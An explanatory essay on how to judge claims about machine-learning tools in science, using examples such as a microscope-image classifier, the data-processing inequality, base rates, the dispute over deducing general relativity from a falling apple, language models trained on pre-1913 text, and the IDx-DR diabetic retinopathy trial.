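# How to tell validated machine-learning tools in science from overclaimed ones

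## What a validated tool is, and what overclaiming is

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples instead of written rules. Scientists use them to read microscope and X-ray images, forecast the weather, stand in for slow simulations, and propose new materials and drugs. Some of these tools have passed years of hard testing, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its developers a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. Others have only one good score on one small dataset. The two kinds can look similar to an outsider because both have high scores.

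A tool is validated when suitable tests have shown that it does a stated job, on stated kinds of cases, to a stated accuracy. An overclaim is a statement about a tool that is stronger or broader than its evidence supports. The same tool can therefore be validated for a narrow job and overclaimed for a wide one. This is why *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a checklist for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, begins with the question of which population the claim covers, which research articles often leave out.

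### How a model gets its score

Suppose a laboratory has 100 labeled microscope images, 70 of healthy cells and 30 of cells infected with a virus. The biologists set 20 images aside (14 healthy, 6 infected) and keep the other 80 as training data, the examples the model learns from. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. It takes in the brightness of every pixel and returns a number between 0 and 1, which the biologists read as the probability of infection. The adjustable numbers start at arbitrary values. A program then repeatedly compares the model's outputs with the labels, computes a penalty for the errors, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the penalty.

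After enough rounds, the penalty on the 80 images may fall almost to zero. That proves little, because a formula with millions of adjustable numbers can memorise 80 images. So the biologists run the finished model on the 20 images they held back, the test data. If it labels 18 of them correctly, its accuracy on the test data is 90%.

Judging whether 90% is good requires a comparison. A rule that answers "healthy" every time would get 14 of the 20 right, or 70%. Such a rule is called a trivial predictor because it learns almost nothing, yet it can still score fairly well. It is one kind of baseline, which is any other method the biologists compare the model with, such as the average brightness of the image or an experienced technician's judgment.

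The labels need the same scrutiny. They form the reference standard, the measurement or judgement that counts as the correct answer. The score measures detection of the virus if a genetic test on each dish supplied the labels, but only agreement with the technician if a technician labelled the images by eye. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined 44 studies of models that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the labels came from a human reading of the same image the model was given, or their origin was unclear. One family of commercial software found 92.3% of the affected teeth in a study where two readers of the same X-rays supplied the labels, and 47.9% in another where two specialists supplied them from separate three-dimensional scans. The studies also differed in size and patients,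 so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

Two faults can inflate the score even when the labels are sound. Leakage is information that reaches the model in training or testing but would be missing in real use. If the biologists photographed one dish twice and put one picture in the training set and the other in the test set, the model can get the right answer by recognising the dish. A shortcut is a feature that goes with the right answer in a particular data set but isn't what the model should detect. The model could detect brightness instead of infection if the infected dishes were photographed on a different day with a brighter lamp. Microscopists call such differences batch effects, and *CellFlux* (2025) lists camera settings, staining and handling by different people as their usual sources.

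A model can get much of its score from shortcuts. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a hip-fracture model that had a c-statistic of 0.78 on its test images. The c-statistic is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, sex, weight and recent history, the figure fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, so the model could hardly detect fractures without these cues.

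### Five claims that run together

Announcements tend to slide from a test score to a discovery in a few sentences. At least five different claims lie along the way.

| Claim | In the microscope example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores well on a test set | It labelled 18 of 20 images correctly | Untouched test data, a sound reference standard, the trivial predictor's score |
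| It will do so on new cases | It will do about as well on next month's dishes, or in another laboratory | Tests on data from other places, instruments and times |
| It is better than present methods | It makes fewer mistakes than the technician | A strong baseline on the same cases, and enough cases to rule out luck |
| It has learned how the phenomenon works | It detects what the virus does to cells | New tasks on which a shortcut would give the wrong answer |
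| It has discovered something important | It has revealed an unknown stage of infection | Independent confirmation, a search of what was already known, a judgement of its weight |

The model got 18 of 20 test images right, so the usual 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 70% to 97%. The lower end is no better than always answering "healthy". More test images from the same laboratory would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't show how accurate the model is elsewhere. Cases from elsewhere differ from those the model was trained on, which is called a distribution shift. External validation checks accuracy under such a shift by testing the model on data from other places, instruments, people or times. A prospective test, in which the biologists write down the model's predictions before anyone knows the outcomes, provides even stronger evidence.

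Models often perform worse on outside data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for heart disease whose median c-statistic was 0.76 on the data used to build them and 0.64 on outside data. About a third of that drop arose because the outside patients were more alike, which made them harder to rank. Averages can also hide which kind of error increased. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a model that, when moved to a group of older injured patients, still detected 86% of true cases but correctly cleared only 70% of unaffected patients, down from 94%, so its false-alarm rate rose fivefold. Performance does not always fall, however. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists two models whose internal scores gave no sign of which would hold up elsewhere: a brain-scan model's accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at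 an outside hospital, while a voice model's score fell from 0.98 to 0.78.

A model may hold up on new cases and still be no improvement on what scientists already have. Suppose the technician labels 17 of the 20 images correctly and the model labels 18. They disagree on three images, and the model is right on two of them. If a coin flip decided who was right on each of those three, the model would do at least that well half the time. Published comparisons are often not much stronger. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference, more than 80% of which claimed to outperform earlier methods. The typical margin was one percentage point. Among the papers on classifying images, 86% had an estimated probability above 5% that the new method was not really better, and 58% had one above 30%. The median test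 set in those papers held 500 images, and showing a one-point gain takes at least eight times as many. Christodoulou and colleagues did not have the raw outputs, so they estimated from other data how often rival models succeed on the same images, but the result held when they varied that estimate.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the number of cases. In *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) ran microscope images through untrained networks with random settings. On one widely used benchmark, which tests whether images group related genes together, these networks did about as well as several large trained models. On another, which tests whether a model can recognise which drug a cell had received, training clearly helped. A good score is therefore weak evidence of learned biology on the gene task and better evidence on the drug task.

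Accurate prediction does not establish understanding. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be, but Isaac Newton could also explain why, with a law that applied to problems Kepler never considered. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits had learned Newton's law of gravitation. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation accounted for) above 0.9999. Then they trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Across five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas. None was Newton's, and three did not include distance. The same search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received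 the true masses, positions and velocities, so the method was capable of finding it. The result concerns one model and one way of training. Vafa and colleagues point to earlier work that recovered Newton's law from orbital data, using a network that had the laws of motion built in.

A discovery must be true, new and worth having, and a test score does not directly measure any of these. A model that recovered the law of gravity unaided would not have made a discovery, because the law has been known for more than three centuries. In 2023, two papers in *Nature* announced over 2.2 million new materials found with AI and 41 made by a robot. According to AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, critics soon showed that most of the 41 were misidentified and the rest were already known. If a mediocre model suggests a drug and the drug works in the laboratory, the laboratory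 result does not depend on how good the model is, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that such a check may be worth more than their checklist.

### A score is a measurement

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) uses an idea from psychology to explain how a score can support one of the larger claims. It treats a benchmark (a fixed task with shared data, a scoring rule and a public ranking) as a measuring instrument, like an intelligence test. An intelligence test yields a count of solved puzzles. Whether that count reveals general ability, or predicts who will do well in a job, depends on assumptions that the count can't establish. The paper writes this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M together with assumptions A supports an inference I. In these terms, an overclaim asserts I when only M has been established.

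In the microscope example the measurement is the empirical error, the average penalty over the n test images:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer for image i, yᵢ is the label, and the penalty ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Two mistakes in 20 images give an average error of 0.10. The biologists want to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over every image the same source could produce. They can treat the error on the test images as an estimate of the expected error if three conditions hold. The test data must be independent of the model, which it isn't if the biologists try thirty versions and report whichever did best on the 20 images. The images must also be independent draws from one unchanging source, and there must be enough of them.

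Freiesleben and Zezulka call this step generalization, and every wider inference has further conditions. Extrapolation to other datasets requires evidence that performance holds across related tasks, data sources and scoring rules. Conceptualization, the move from "sorts this laboratory's images" to "detects infection", requires a task, cases and a scoring rule that represent infection properly. A claim that nobody could predict better requires varied models, plenty of data and measurements of the features that matter. A decision to act on the scores requires a rule that reflects real costs and benefits, is fair across groups and does no wider harm. They propose stating the intended inference, listing its conditions, gathering evidence for and against each, and then narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports.

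It is useful to narrow a claim to what the evidence supports. On ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs, the best reported error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. When researchers later rebuilt the test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. ImageNet results therefore support claims about which model is better, but not the claim that a model errs on 3.57% of photographs.

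The procedure also limits pessimistic conclusions. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 submitted models tried to predict how American teenagers were faring at 15, and the best scored 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. This result suggests that predictions of this sort will probably be poor on the data usually available. It doesn't show that lives are unpredictable, because the data covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 recorded features, and later interviews turned up influences the survey had missed.

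On this account, validity belongs to an inference from a score, not to the model alone. Medical statisticians have reached a similar view from practice. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that "validation" is ill-defined and that many models that have undergone it perform poorly. Van Calster and colleagues would stop calling models validated altogether, because patients, instruments and treatments keep changing. That seems too strict for everyday use, as long as anyone who calls a model validated also states what task it was validated for, on which cases, and how accurate it was.

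### Two errors, and why the cheap checks come first

Freiesleben and Zezulka set no general level at which the evidence becomes sufficient, and they could hardly do so, because the level depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a bad tool is accepted, patients have needless biopsies, laboratories chase false leads, and public money is spent on the basis of predictions that do not hold. If a good tool is rejected, scientists are left with a slower or less accurate method, and nobody notices the loss. If accepting a bad tool does harm A and rejecting a good one does harm B, acceptance makes sense only when the probability that the tool is good exceeds A / (A + B). For a program that suggests which dishes to look at first, a probability of just over 50% might be enough. Where a false acceptance does nine times as much harm as a false rejection, the probability must exceed 90%.

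A poor test can make a tool look better or worse than it is. A model that detects disease the human readers missed will score lower if those readers supplied the labels. Overrating some tools also leads people to underrate others. AI Snake Oil describes researchers who could not publish sound work because their scores were lower than inflated ones already in print.

A first-principles check tests a claim against known laws, arithmetic or the content of the input, without using the model's reported results. It may take ten minutes, whereas a prospective trial can take years. Because one failed condition is enough to invalidate an inference, it makes sense to start with the quick checks. AI Snake Oil gives the example of models reported to predict the onset of civil war with scores well above 90%. Scores that high should have aroused suspicion before anyone opened the data, and the cause was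 leakage. Quick checks can only rule a claim out, so a tool that passes them still needs the slower tests.

The first questions to ask about a tool are whether the claim is possible at all and whether the input contains the answer. The next are whether the test was fair, whether a simpler method does as well, and whether the tool's predictions remain consistent with known laws outside its training data. Then come the results of blind contests, outside trials and routine use, and, for a claimed discovery, whether it is real, new and important. The last step is to compare the announcement with what the evidence supports.

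## Is the claim possible? Checks to make before looking at any results

Some claims about a tool can be ruled out before anyone runs it. A reader can often identify them by comparing the model's inputs with the outputs it should produce and asking whether any method could get from one to the other. The answer does not depend on how the model works or how large it is.

### Can the input carry the answer?

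Suppose a camera photographs number plates at night, and the pictures are so blurred that a 3 and an 8 look identical, while the other eight digits stay distinct. A program can then only guess between 3 and 8. If all ten digits are equally common, the best possible accuracy on a single digit is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. If a company reports 99% on such pictures, its program must be using other information, such as the file names. A larger network would not raise the 90% limit, because the pictures contain nothing that distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

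Information theory has a general form of this argument, the data-processing inequality. Let Y be the target, X the input and Z the model's output. The mutual information I(Y;X) is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero when X and Y are statistically independent. If the model has access to Y only through X, then

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X)

Sharpening, denoising and extra network layers are all processing. They can make information easier to use, which helps a lot in practice, but they cannot add any. This limit also applies to trained models. A model trained on a million faces can turn a blurred face into a sharp one, but the eyelashes it draws are typical of faces in general and are not evidence about the eyelashes of the person in the picture. If two people's blurred pictures are identical, the model cannot tell the people apart.

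The sample can also limit what a test can detect. Suppose a blood test for early cancer looks for one mutation in the DNA fragments that tumours shed. A tube holds 10,000 copies of the genome, and a small tumour supplies one in every 100,000. The expected number of tumour copies in the tube is 0.1, so the chance that it holds at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. No program can find a mutation that isn't in the tube, so the test couldn't detect 80% of such tumours without counting false alarms. If the test instead looked for 100 mutations, all of which the tumour carries, the expected number of mutated fragments would be 10, and the tube would almost certainly hold at least one. So judging such a claim requires knowing how many mutations the test looks for.

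### Laws, symmetries and limiting cases

The blood test also has a limiting case, an extreme at which the right answer is already known. As a tumour shrinks towards nothing, the detection rate has to fall towards the false-alarm rate. If a company reports the same high detection rate for tumours of every size, even the smallest, the test is probably picking up something other than the tumour, such as the patients' age or the hospital that drew the blood.

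Physical laws set other limits. Suppose a model proposes a material for a solar cell with one light-absorbing layer, and predicts that the cell will turn 45% of ordinary sunlight into electricity. In 1961, William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the limit that thermodynamics sets on the efficiency of such a cell, and its modern value is about 34%. The prediction is therefore wrong, however well the model scored on known materials. Laboratory cells with two stacked layers have slightly exceeded 34%, but the limit applies only to cells with a single layer.

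Symmetries can show what a model must rely on. A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics the same, such as giving everything the same constant velocity. Passengers in a closed carriage moving steadily on a perfectly smooth track therefore cannot measure their speed, and neither can a phone's accelerometer. A model that estimates a train's speed from accelerometer data during steady travel may well work, but it must be using the rattle of the wheels. The user therefore knows before seeing any results that the tool depends on the track and needs a test on another line.

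Chaos limits prediction even when every law is known. In a chaotic system, small errors grow roughly exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, a forecast that starts with error ε and becomes useless at error E lasts for

T = d × log₂(E/ε)

If errors double every two days and the starting error is one hundredth of the tolerable error, the forecast lasts about 13 days. Measurements ten times as accurate would extend that to 20 days. Forecasting the rain on one particular afternoon three months ahead would require a starting error about 35 trillion times smaller than the tolerable one. In the real atmosphere, forecasts fail even sooner, because errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large weather systems. But this limit applies to predicting the weather at particular times. Seasonal averages depend partly on slow influences such as ocean temperatures, so a modest claim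 about whether next winter will be warmer than usual can be reasonable.

### What base rates imply

A detector can break no law and still be unable to do what its headline promises. Suppose 1% of the people who take a test have the disease. The test has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of those who have the disease, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of those who don't. For 10,000 people the results look like this:

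| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No alarm | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are right, or about 8%. In general, with prevalence p, sensitivity s and specificity c, the share of alarms that are right is

sp / [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)]

Developers often test a detector on equal numbers of sick and healthy people. In such a test, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be right in 90% of its alarms. At 1% prevalence, developers would have to raise its specificity to about 99.1% for even half of its alarms to be right. The original detector is 90% accurate at that prevalence, while a predictor that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate.

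The detector may still be useful. An alarm raises a person's chance of having the disease from 1% to 8%, and no alarm lowers it to about 0.1%. If a second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, two alarms raise the chance to 45%. The same arithmetic applies to a chemist who uses a model with these error rates to screen candidate materials, 1% of which work. By making only the flagged ones, the chemist succeeds about once in 12 attempts instead of once in 100. That could save months of work, though anyone who read that the model was "90% accurate" would probably expect nine successes in ten.

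### General relativity from three frames of a falling apple

Several of these checks apply to a long-running dispute about how much physics could be inferred from a video of a falling apple. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a very clever civilisation that receives pictures from another universe, one bit per second, and works out that universe's physics from a handful of them. He concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time) as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. He adds that it might even guess general relativity from one frame that showed a bent blade of grass.

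titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist, disputed this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). titotal took the passage to mean that the frames would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable and general relativity fairly probable, while granting that other readings were possible.

The first thing to calculate is what three frames can reveal about the fall. A typical webcam takes 30 frames a second, so the interval τ between frames is 1/30 of a second. If the apple's distances below some starting point are y₀, y₁ and y₂, the acceleration follows from the second difference:

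y₂ − 2y₁ + y₀ = gτ² = 9.8 / 900 m ≈ 1.1 cm

Suppose each position has an independent error of 1 mm. The second difference doubles the middle position, so its error is √(1² + 2² + 1²) = √6 ≈ 2.4 mm, about 22% of the 1.1 cm second difference. The three frames therefore give g as 9.8 metres per second squared, plus or minus about 2.2.

Even that is generous, because the webcam records pixels, and nobody can convert the result to metres and seconds without knowing the frame rate and the size of something in the picture. A parabola also passes exactly through any three such points, so testing whether the acceleration is constant takes a fourth frame. A reading guide to the essay, *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, makes the weaker claim that a large team of scientists could get something like Galileo's law of fall from one or two frames. Two positions give a speed but no acceleration, so the team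 would need another clue, such as motion blur, which shows how fast the apple was moving during a single exposure.

The effects of general relativity are much harder still to detect. At the Earth's surface, its corrections to Newton's law are of order GM/rc², or about 0.7 parts in a billion, where M and r are the Earth's mass and radius and c is the speed of light. They would change a second difference of 1.1 cm by 8 × 10⁻¹² metres, less than a tenth of the width of an atom. Reducing the 1 mm errors to that size by averaging would take about 10¹⁷ sets of three frames, or more than 300 million years of filming. Even then, the shift couldn't be attributed to general relativity, because a very slightly heavier Earth would produce the same shift under Newton's law.

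Three uncompressed frames of 640 by 480 pixels contain about 22 million bits, far more than anyone needs to write down Einstein's equations, but they provide almost no evidence for choosing between the two theories. When two theories' predictions differ by δ and the measurement error is σ, the expected evidence for the true theory over the other is δ²/2σ² in natural units. For these frames, that is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits, even if the Earth's mass is known exactly. titotal makes the same point with a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on, which records hardly more useful information than a toy camera would. Yudkowsky's essay accepts that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation (strictly, no statistical dependence of any kind). He denies only that the theoretical limit is anywhere near human performance.

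The frames also fit too many explanations. As titotal points out, the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Anyone who explains the fall by the mutual attraction of masses has to suppose an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. A second apple would make matters worse, because the attraction between two apples is so weak. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart accelerate towards each other at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder than gravity pulls them together. To measure such an attraction, Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance with heavy lead balls and shield it from the air. The grass doesn't help either, since a blade twice as stiff in gravity twice as strong would bend in the same way. The pictures in titotal's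 post were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither theory of gravity.

The best reply to titotal came from a reader in the discussion below the post, and it starts from Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If both theories predict the same frames, the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, so the frames favour Newton no more than they favour Einstein. The ranking then depends on the prior odds. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner follows Solomonoff induction, which gives each computable hypothesis a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program for it. The reader argued that general relativity might do well on that measure, because its field equations fit on one line for anyone fluent in the geometry of curved spaces:

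R_μν − ½Rg_μν + Λg_μν = κT_μν

Newton's law may seem simpler only because people take flat space for granted. titotal answered that Newton's law needs far fewer symbols, and that a programmer simulating a room would use a constant downward force instead of either theory. The reader objected that the program that runs fastest doesn't necessarily express the simplest law.

Neither of them counted the bits. Simplicity also depends on what else a theory has to explain. Einstein needed a theory of gravity that was consistent with a constant speed of light, which made general relativity a natural choice. A reasoner with three frames of an apple has no evidence about the speed of light, so it lacks Einstein's strongest reason for choosing general relativity.

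titotal wins on the evidence. The frames give general relativity no advantage over Newton, and they give neither theory much advantage over a plain downward pull. Yudkowsky can defend his actual sentence, which concerns the hypotheses a reasoner would consider and allows Newton the lead. A reasoner that worked through simple theories in order would reach general relativity sooner or later. But it could have done so before the first frame, so the apple deserves little of the credit. The spaceship is a partial exception, because Einstein set out from the very fact that an observer in a closed cabin can't tell gravity from acceleration. titotal's rival explanation is therefore also a route to the theory, for a reasoner able to see it.

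Many claims about machine-made hypotheses are based on a program listing the right explanation among many others. If the list has 1,000 explanations, someone still has to find about 10 bits of evidence to pick out the right one.

### Training a model only on older physics

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test with a much richer input, which is to train a language model on what people had written by 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report based on an article in *Nature*, 张 (2026) describes several teams that have begun building such models and concludes that the models remain a long way from an Einstein-style breakthrough.

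Unlike the apple example, this task passes the check. By 1911 physicists had special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces and Einstein's first papers on gravity and acceleration. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. But a model can use only what is in its own training text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained the model in *A Language Model from 1913* on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English. Almost 98% came from one collection of library books and 0.13% from Royal Society papers. Einstein published in German, so an English-only model may fail to find general relativity simply because most of the relevant physics was missing from its training text.

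The opposite fault is leakage from later years. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. It could give details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, although they call such models free of contamination by construction. The later text probably came from misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Luo and colleagues cite another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that produced the words "Digitized by Google". They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from their own training text, then measured the probability their model assigned to short descriptions of historical events. The probability was lower for events after 1913, while a modern model's probabilities stayed fairly flat. This is good evidence that the filtering worked on average, but it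 would not detect a single footnote about curved space, which would be enough to spoil this particular test.

The results so far are limited. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it facts such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. 张 reports that the model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Usually it failed, writing plausible period prose without connecting the facts. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, so any success on gravity would have come partly from the prompt. *GPT-1905* describes a later version trained on text up to 1905, which adds Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron.

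These failures reveal little about stronger systems, because the models are too weak to be expected to discover general relativity. On a set of easy school science questions, Luo and colleagues' model scored 43%, while a smaller modern model scored 77%. Given examples of computer code, Levine and colleagues' model could only write correct programs of about one line or make small changes to the examples.

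In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues from first principles that language models could not make Einstein's discovery. Einstein had too little data to reach his theory by induction, and nobody can deduce a theory's premises, so the premises must have come from a leap that Zahavy thinks such models are structurally unable to make. A model might well derive the theory once someone supplied Einstein's assumptions. The point about scarce data is sound and matches the apple calculation. The claim of structural inability is much weaker, because no physical law or count of information implies it. There is also some evidence against it. In May 2026 an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to 张, the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan regards this as a real conceptual advance that introduced small new abstractions, although it combined ideas already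 in the literature.

### When a check should have a veto

Philosophers disagree about what thought alone can establish. James Robert Brown holds that a few thought experiments give direct insight into the laws of nature, and his favourite is Galileo's. If heavy stones fall faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down, yet the pair weighs more and should fall faster. The contradiction disappears only if all stones fall at the same rate. John Norton replies that thought experiments are ordinary arguments presented as vivid scenes, and are no more reliable than their premises. One premise of Galileo's argument is that only weight affects the speed of fall, which is untrue of a feather in air. Norton's view is more useful for judging a tool, because anyone can list premises and check them.

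A sound calculation with a false premise can mislead people for decades. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated from the Earth's rate of heat loss that it was between 20 and 400 million years old. He assumed that heat moves through the interior only by conduction and that nothing inside generates heat. Both assumptions were wrong. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Geologists who had argued for a much longer history were right, although they could not say where the calculation failed.

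A first-principles check should therefore rule out a claim only when the check's premises plainly hold in that case. It can rule out the claim about blurred number plates if the pictures of a 3 and an 8 really are identical, and the claim about the solar cell if the cell really has one absorbing layer and is in ordinary sunlight.

If the premises of this check are only probable, the check should still come first, and its result should determine how much evidence the claim needs. Suppose that one in 1,000 claims of a certain kind is true, and that leakage or luck gives one in 20 false claims an excellent score. Out of 1,000 claims, about 50 false ones and at most one true one will score that well, so a claim with an excellent score has only about a 2% chance of being true. It therefore makes sense to look for leakage before discussing what the discovery means. Physicists took a similar approach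 in 2011, when the OPERA experiment in Italy measured neutrinos arriving about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. Most of them expected a mistake, because relativity had passed a century of tests. The team still published the measurement and asked others to examine it, and later traced most of the discrepancy to a badly connected optical cable. Rejecting the measurement outright would have led to the same conclusion about relativity without revealing the fault.

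"No expert can see it" is a much weaker argument than any of these, because an image can contain information that people can't see. Two groups of pictures might differ, on average, by only 0.05 standard deviations in each of 10,000 pixels. A person would see no difference, and no single pixel would be enough to tell the groups apart. But if the pixels vary independently, a program that combines the evidence from all of them can separate the groups by 0.05 × √10,000 = 5 standard deviations, which is enough to sort more than 99% of the pictures correctly. Neighbouring pixels in real images vary together, so the gain is usually smaller, but it can still be large enough to matter. Networks have identified patients' sex and race from medical images in which specialists could see neither.

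## When images alone are enough

An image can contain information that no expert can see, so looking at a few examples won't show whether an image-based tool could work. It is more useful to ask whether the image contains the answer, whether the task requires anything besides the image (a medical history, another measurement, a scale), and whether it requires a model at all, since visual inspection or a simple measurement might be enough.

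### What a yes requires

An image contains the answer if the condition itself changes the picture, and if images with and without the condition still differ when the camera, clinic and kind of patient are the same. If they differ only because of the camera or clinic, a model can seem to detect the condition while relying on a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain in the chest, so drains and collapsed lungs appear together in hospital archives, and *SHORTKIT-ML* lists chest drains among the documented shortcuts in medical imaging. A model that detects the drain will score well on patients who have already been treated, but may miss a collapsed lung in someone who hasn't.

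The job needs something beside the image if two patients with identical pictures could have different answers and other information could tell them apart. If Y is the answer, X the image and H everything else on record, the image is enough when

P(Y | X, H) = P(Y | X)

An image alone is enough when the rest of the record wouldn't change the probabilities for someone who already has the image. Images often lack a scale. For example, you can't tell a mole's width in millimetres from a photograph unless the picture includes a ruler or the photographer recorded the distance.

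Whether images alone are enough depends on the question as well as the image. A photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, can show whether diabetes has already damaged it. Predicting who will develop such damage within two years is harder. According to *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers*, one system's image-based prediction had a c-statistic of 0.79 on internal data and 0.70 on outside data. Adding clinical risk factors raised these only to 0.81 and 0.71, and the predictions remained far from certain. For glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, *Performance of a Deep Learning System and Performance of Optometrists* recommends photographs for screening only, because a diagnosis also depends on eye pressure, family history, a visual field test and a scan of the retina's layers. The system in that study had found 95.6% of the cases worth referring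 in the Chinese population it was developed on, but only 33.3% in a British group.

A model is worth having if people are too slow, too scarce or too inaccurate to do the job and no simple measurement can do it. A laboratory can test this by giving fifty images to an expert and also computing simple measurements, such as average brightness, colour and size. If infected cells are twice as wide as healthy ones, for example, a program that measures width is enough.

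### Diabetic retinopathy, where a photograph is nearly enough

Diabetes damages the small vessels of the retina. They bulge, bleed and leak, leaving red dots, blots and yellow deposits that a camera can photograph through the pupil. Specialists grade this disease, diabetic retinopathy, largely from these marks on photographs, so a photograph contains most of the information needed to grade it. A model could also be useful because fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get eye exams as often as recommended.

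The best-known test is a trial of IDx-DR, a system that gives a result without a doctor reading the image. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The developers froze the software before the trial began. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training, and the software reported more than mild retinopathy, absent or mild retinopathy, or an image too poor to judge.

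For the reference standard, specialist photographers took stereoscopic pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina. They also made optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which measure the retina's thickness. A reading centre in Wisconsin graded the results. The labels therefore came from better evidence than the software had, unlike those in most of the dental studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed.

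Abràmoff and colleagues could fully analyse 819 patients. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After correcting for having deliberately recruited some higher-risk patients, they estimated sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% set in advance. The 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could still be below the target. If the software had been wrong about all 40 patients who lacked a reference grade, sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, which is a reason to value the outside reading centre and the fixed targets. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the system, IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

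An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study. The experts in that study graded the same flat photographs that the software received, so they could not label disease visible only with depth or a wider view. Abràmoff and colleagues list this among the likely reasons for the drop in sensitivity, along with less skilled photographers and a less selected group of patients.

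The trial also found a limit to the photographs. Diabetes can make the centre of the retina swell, and photographs may not show this change in thickness. OCT found swelling in 19 patients, but the graders recognised it in only 6 of them from photographs. The software flagged 16 of the 19 for referral, though its output doesn't distinguish swelling from other damage. A clear result also doesn't mean that the eye is healthy. The software wasn't designed to detect glaucoma, and it did not flag 6 of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of the disease.

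Field results since then support the narrow claim. A different system, ARDA, has screened more than 600,000 people in southern India. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, audited 4,537 of its images from 45 sites and found 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity for severe disease. The four severe cases it graded too low were graded moderate, which still led to a referral. Only 3.7% of the gradable images showed severe disease, so only about half of its severe grades were right. These figures probably overstate the system's accuracy a little, because the audit kept only images on which three graders reached agreement, and the graders worked from the same photographs as the software.

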